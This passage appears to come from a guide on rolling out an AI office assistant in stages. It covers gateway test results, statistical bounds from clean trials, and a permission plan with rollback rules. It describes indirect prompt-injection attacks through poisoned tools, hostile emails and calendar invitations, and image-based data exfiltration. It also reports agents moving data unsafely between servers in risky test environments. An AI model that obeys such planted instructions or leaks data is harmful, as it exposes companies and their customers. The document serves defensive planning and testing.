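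Testing connections separately also leaves the combination untested, so the company has to repeat its earlier tests at every stage with everything connected so far. If it wants to learn sooner whether the full assistant is worthwhile, it can try all three connections together on test accounts with invented customers, where a leak would do no harm.

Delay may also push staff towards unapproved tools. An employee who can't use the office assistant for email may paste messages into a personal chatbot or install a connector from the internet, and the company will have no record of it. In the office example, an employee has already downloaded the database server. This risk is a good reason to make the first stage useful and to tell staff when the next one is due. It is a weaker reason to connect everything at once, since the company can scan its network for unapproved servers and speed up the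 rollout if it finds more.

Some developers would put a central gateway in front of the connectors and add many at once. Zheng and colleagues tested seven gateways, some that show the model every tool from the start and others that let it search for tools as needed. The table gives average results with GPT-5.4.

| Measure | Shows every tool | Lets the model search |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no irrelevant tools | 87.2% | 85.1% |
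| Tasks completed, 1,500 irrelevant tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded, no irrelevant tools | 47.2% | 30.9% |

A search-based gateway can therefore handle very many tools without making the assistant perform worse, at least with a capable model. With the older GPT-5.1, such gateways completed only 47.5% of tasks, compared with 75.3% for the other kind. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

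Almost all the security improvement was against attacks through poisoned tools, which the model was less likely to see. Search-based gateways gave no clear protection against instructions in returned data, such as an email. The tests used the gateways' default settings, so a company that wrote strict rules about recipients might do better. But someone has to write and test those rules for each tool, which is much of the work that gradual expansion spreads out. A gateway is a good reason to shorten the stages and add harmless sources in groups.

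### What a quiet trial shows

Suppose the assistant completes 300 tasks without a fault. Its true fault rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the tasks are independent and alike, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true failure rate were higher than 1%, a run of 300 clean tasks would happen less than 5% of the time. For *n* clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

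| Tasks without a fault | 95% upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

At the 1% bound, an assistant that handles 300 tasks a month would still make about three mistakes a month. The bound also assumes that the tasks are alike. If 280 of the 300 were questions about the calendar and only 20 were changes to it, the bound for changes is 13.9%.

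The calculation counts a task as clean if nobody noticed a fault, so it misses any faults that reviewers overlooked. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, warn that a low rate of corrections may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend occasionally planting known errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is about 75%, and the bound after 300 apparently clean tasks rises from 1% to about 1.3%. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, the bound would be about 7%.

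A trial can also show no problems because its data contains nothing risky. *MCPHunt* (2026) measured how often agents moved data unsafely from one server to another. In harmless test environments, no model did this. In risky environments, such as a project whose history included changes of login credentials, GPT-5.4 moved data unsafely in 19% to 27% of cases, depending on the environment. A company that tests its assistant on tidy sample data may therefore see no unsafe transfers until the assistant starts working with real files.

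If nobody attacked the assistant during the 300 tasks, the trial provides no evidence about its resistance to attacks, and the upper bound on an attack's success rate is still 100%. Planting test attacks helps, but 300 failed copies of one attack are evidence only about that attack. An attacker may also wait until the assistant has access to something worth stealing.

A good work record justifies less trust in an AI assistant than in a new employee, though people often compare the two. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), new employees usually start with supervised, limited or reversible duties and get more responsibility as they prove their judgement. An employee who handles ordinary mail well for a year would probably also refuse a stranger's written order to send out the customer list, but a year of good work by an assistant is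 much weaker evidence that it would refuse. If the supplier replaces the model, the record is also for a system the company no longer uses.

### A staged plan for the office assistant

*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, recommends that most companies begin with agents that only retrieve and summarise approved information, or that prepare actions for a person to approve. The following plan for the wholesaler stays within those limits. The counts assume that employees write all the text in the customer records.

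| Stage | Permissions | Paths for stealing data | Paths to unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only calendar | Read the employee's own calendar | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Calendar changes with approval | Also change the time or room of an existing meeting | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Restricted mailbox | Also read mail from a meeting's guests and, with approval, write to them | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
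| Limited database queries | Also look up the contact details of one customer at a time | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

**Read-only calendar.** The zero holds only if the assistant has no web tool and the chat window does not load outside images or links, since ReLeak used an image to send data out. An outsider's invitation could still cause the assistant to give a wrong answer. Before the company moves on, an employee checks 300 answers against the calendar, and a tester plants instructions in invitations. The tester also tries to change a meeting using the assistant's token, and the attempt must fail. The company records every question, tool result and answer, along with the model and connector versions. It disconnects the calendar if the token turns out to permit changes or if any data goes to an unknown address.

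**Calendar changes with approval.** Calendar changes create a new path for information to leave the company, because the calendar sends updates to outside guests. The assistant can't add guests or edit notes, so an update can carry very little information. The employee approves each change on a screen that ordinary code builds from the tool call. The company plants errors in some requests to test whether employees still read them, and it practices restoring a damaged calendar. The log also records each proposed change, the employee's decision and the calendar entry before the change. The company returns to read-only access if more than one approved change in 100 proves wrong, or if employees miss more than a fifth of the planted errors.

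At five changes a day, 300 real changes would take 12 weeks. The company can shorten this by making some of the changes on a copy of the calendar, although the copy will not reproduce every oddity of real meetings.

The restricted mailbox stage opens seven new paths for stealing data, more than any other stage. Limiting senders and recipients does not remove any of these paths, but it means an attacker has to be a guest at a meeting, control a guest's account or get a guest to forward a message. The mail server or a gateway must enforce both limits. Testers write hostile emails from a permitted address and adapt them after each failure. Their tests include forwarded messages and suppliers with similar names. They also repeat all the calendar tests, because the mailbox's tool descriptions are now in the model's context. The company keeps the full text of each draft and a list of the messages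 the model had read before writing it. A single email to an unapproved recipient ends the stage.

The assistant gets one fixed database query and can't write its own commands. Testers ask for other fields, request hundreds of customers in a row, and try to get a customer's details into an email or calendar update. The log records who asked for which customer and why. The company withdraws access if a query returns a field outside the agreed list, or if the number of lookups jumps without explanation.

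The company could avoid adding any paths at this stage by allowing database queries only in separate sessions that have memory switched off and can't send or change anything. Employees would then have to copy a customer's address into an email themselves, a small inconvenience that is worth accepting unless they need to do it many times a day. Under the six agencies' advice, the company should not connect the database at all if the records are sensitive.

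Weber and Taneja propose a useful rule for moving between stages. An agent gains independence only after evidence of good work and a recorded human decision, but loses it automatically when quality falls. Their formula needs adjusting because it requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier, so an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never advance. A fixed maximum correction rate would avoid this. Their small pilot measured the quality of written answers and did not test whether the rule prevents harm.

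To return to an earlier stage, the company has to revoke the token, not just hide the tool from the model. It should also return to the previous stage when a supplier changes the model or a tool's description, and stay there until the assistant passes the tests again. Going back can't recover data that have already left the company, so before the mailbox stage it needs to decide who will read the logs, warn the customers and change the passwords.
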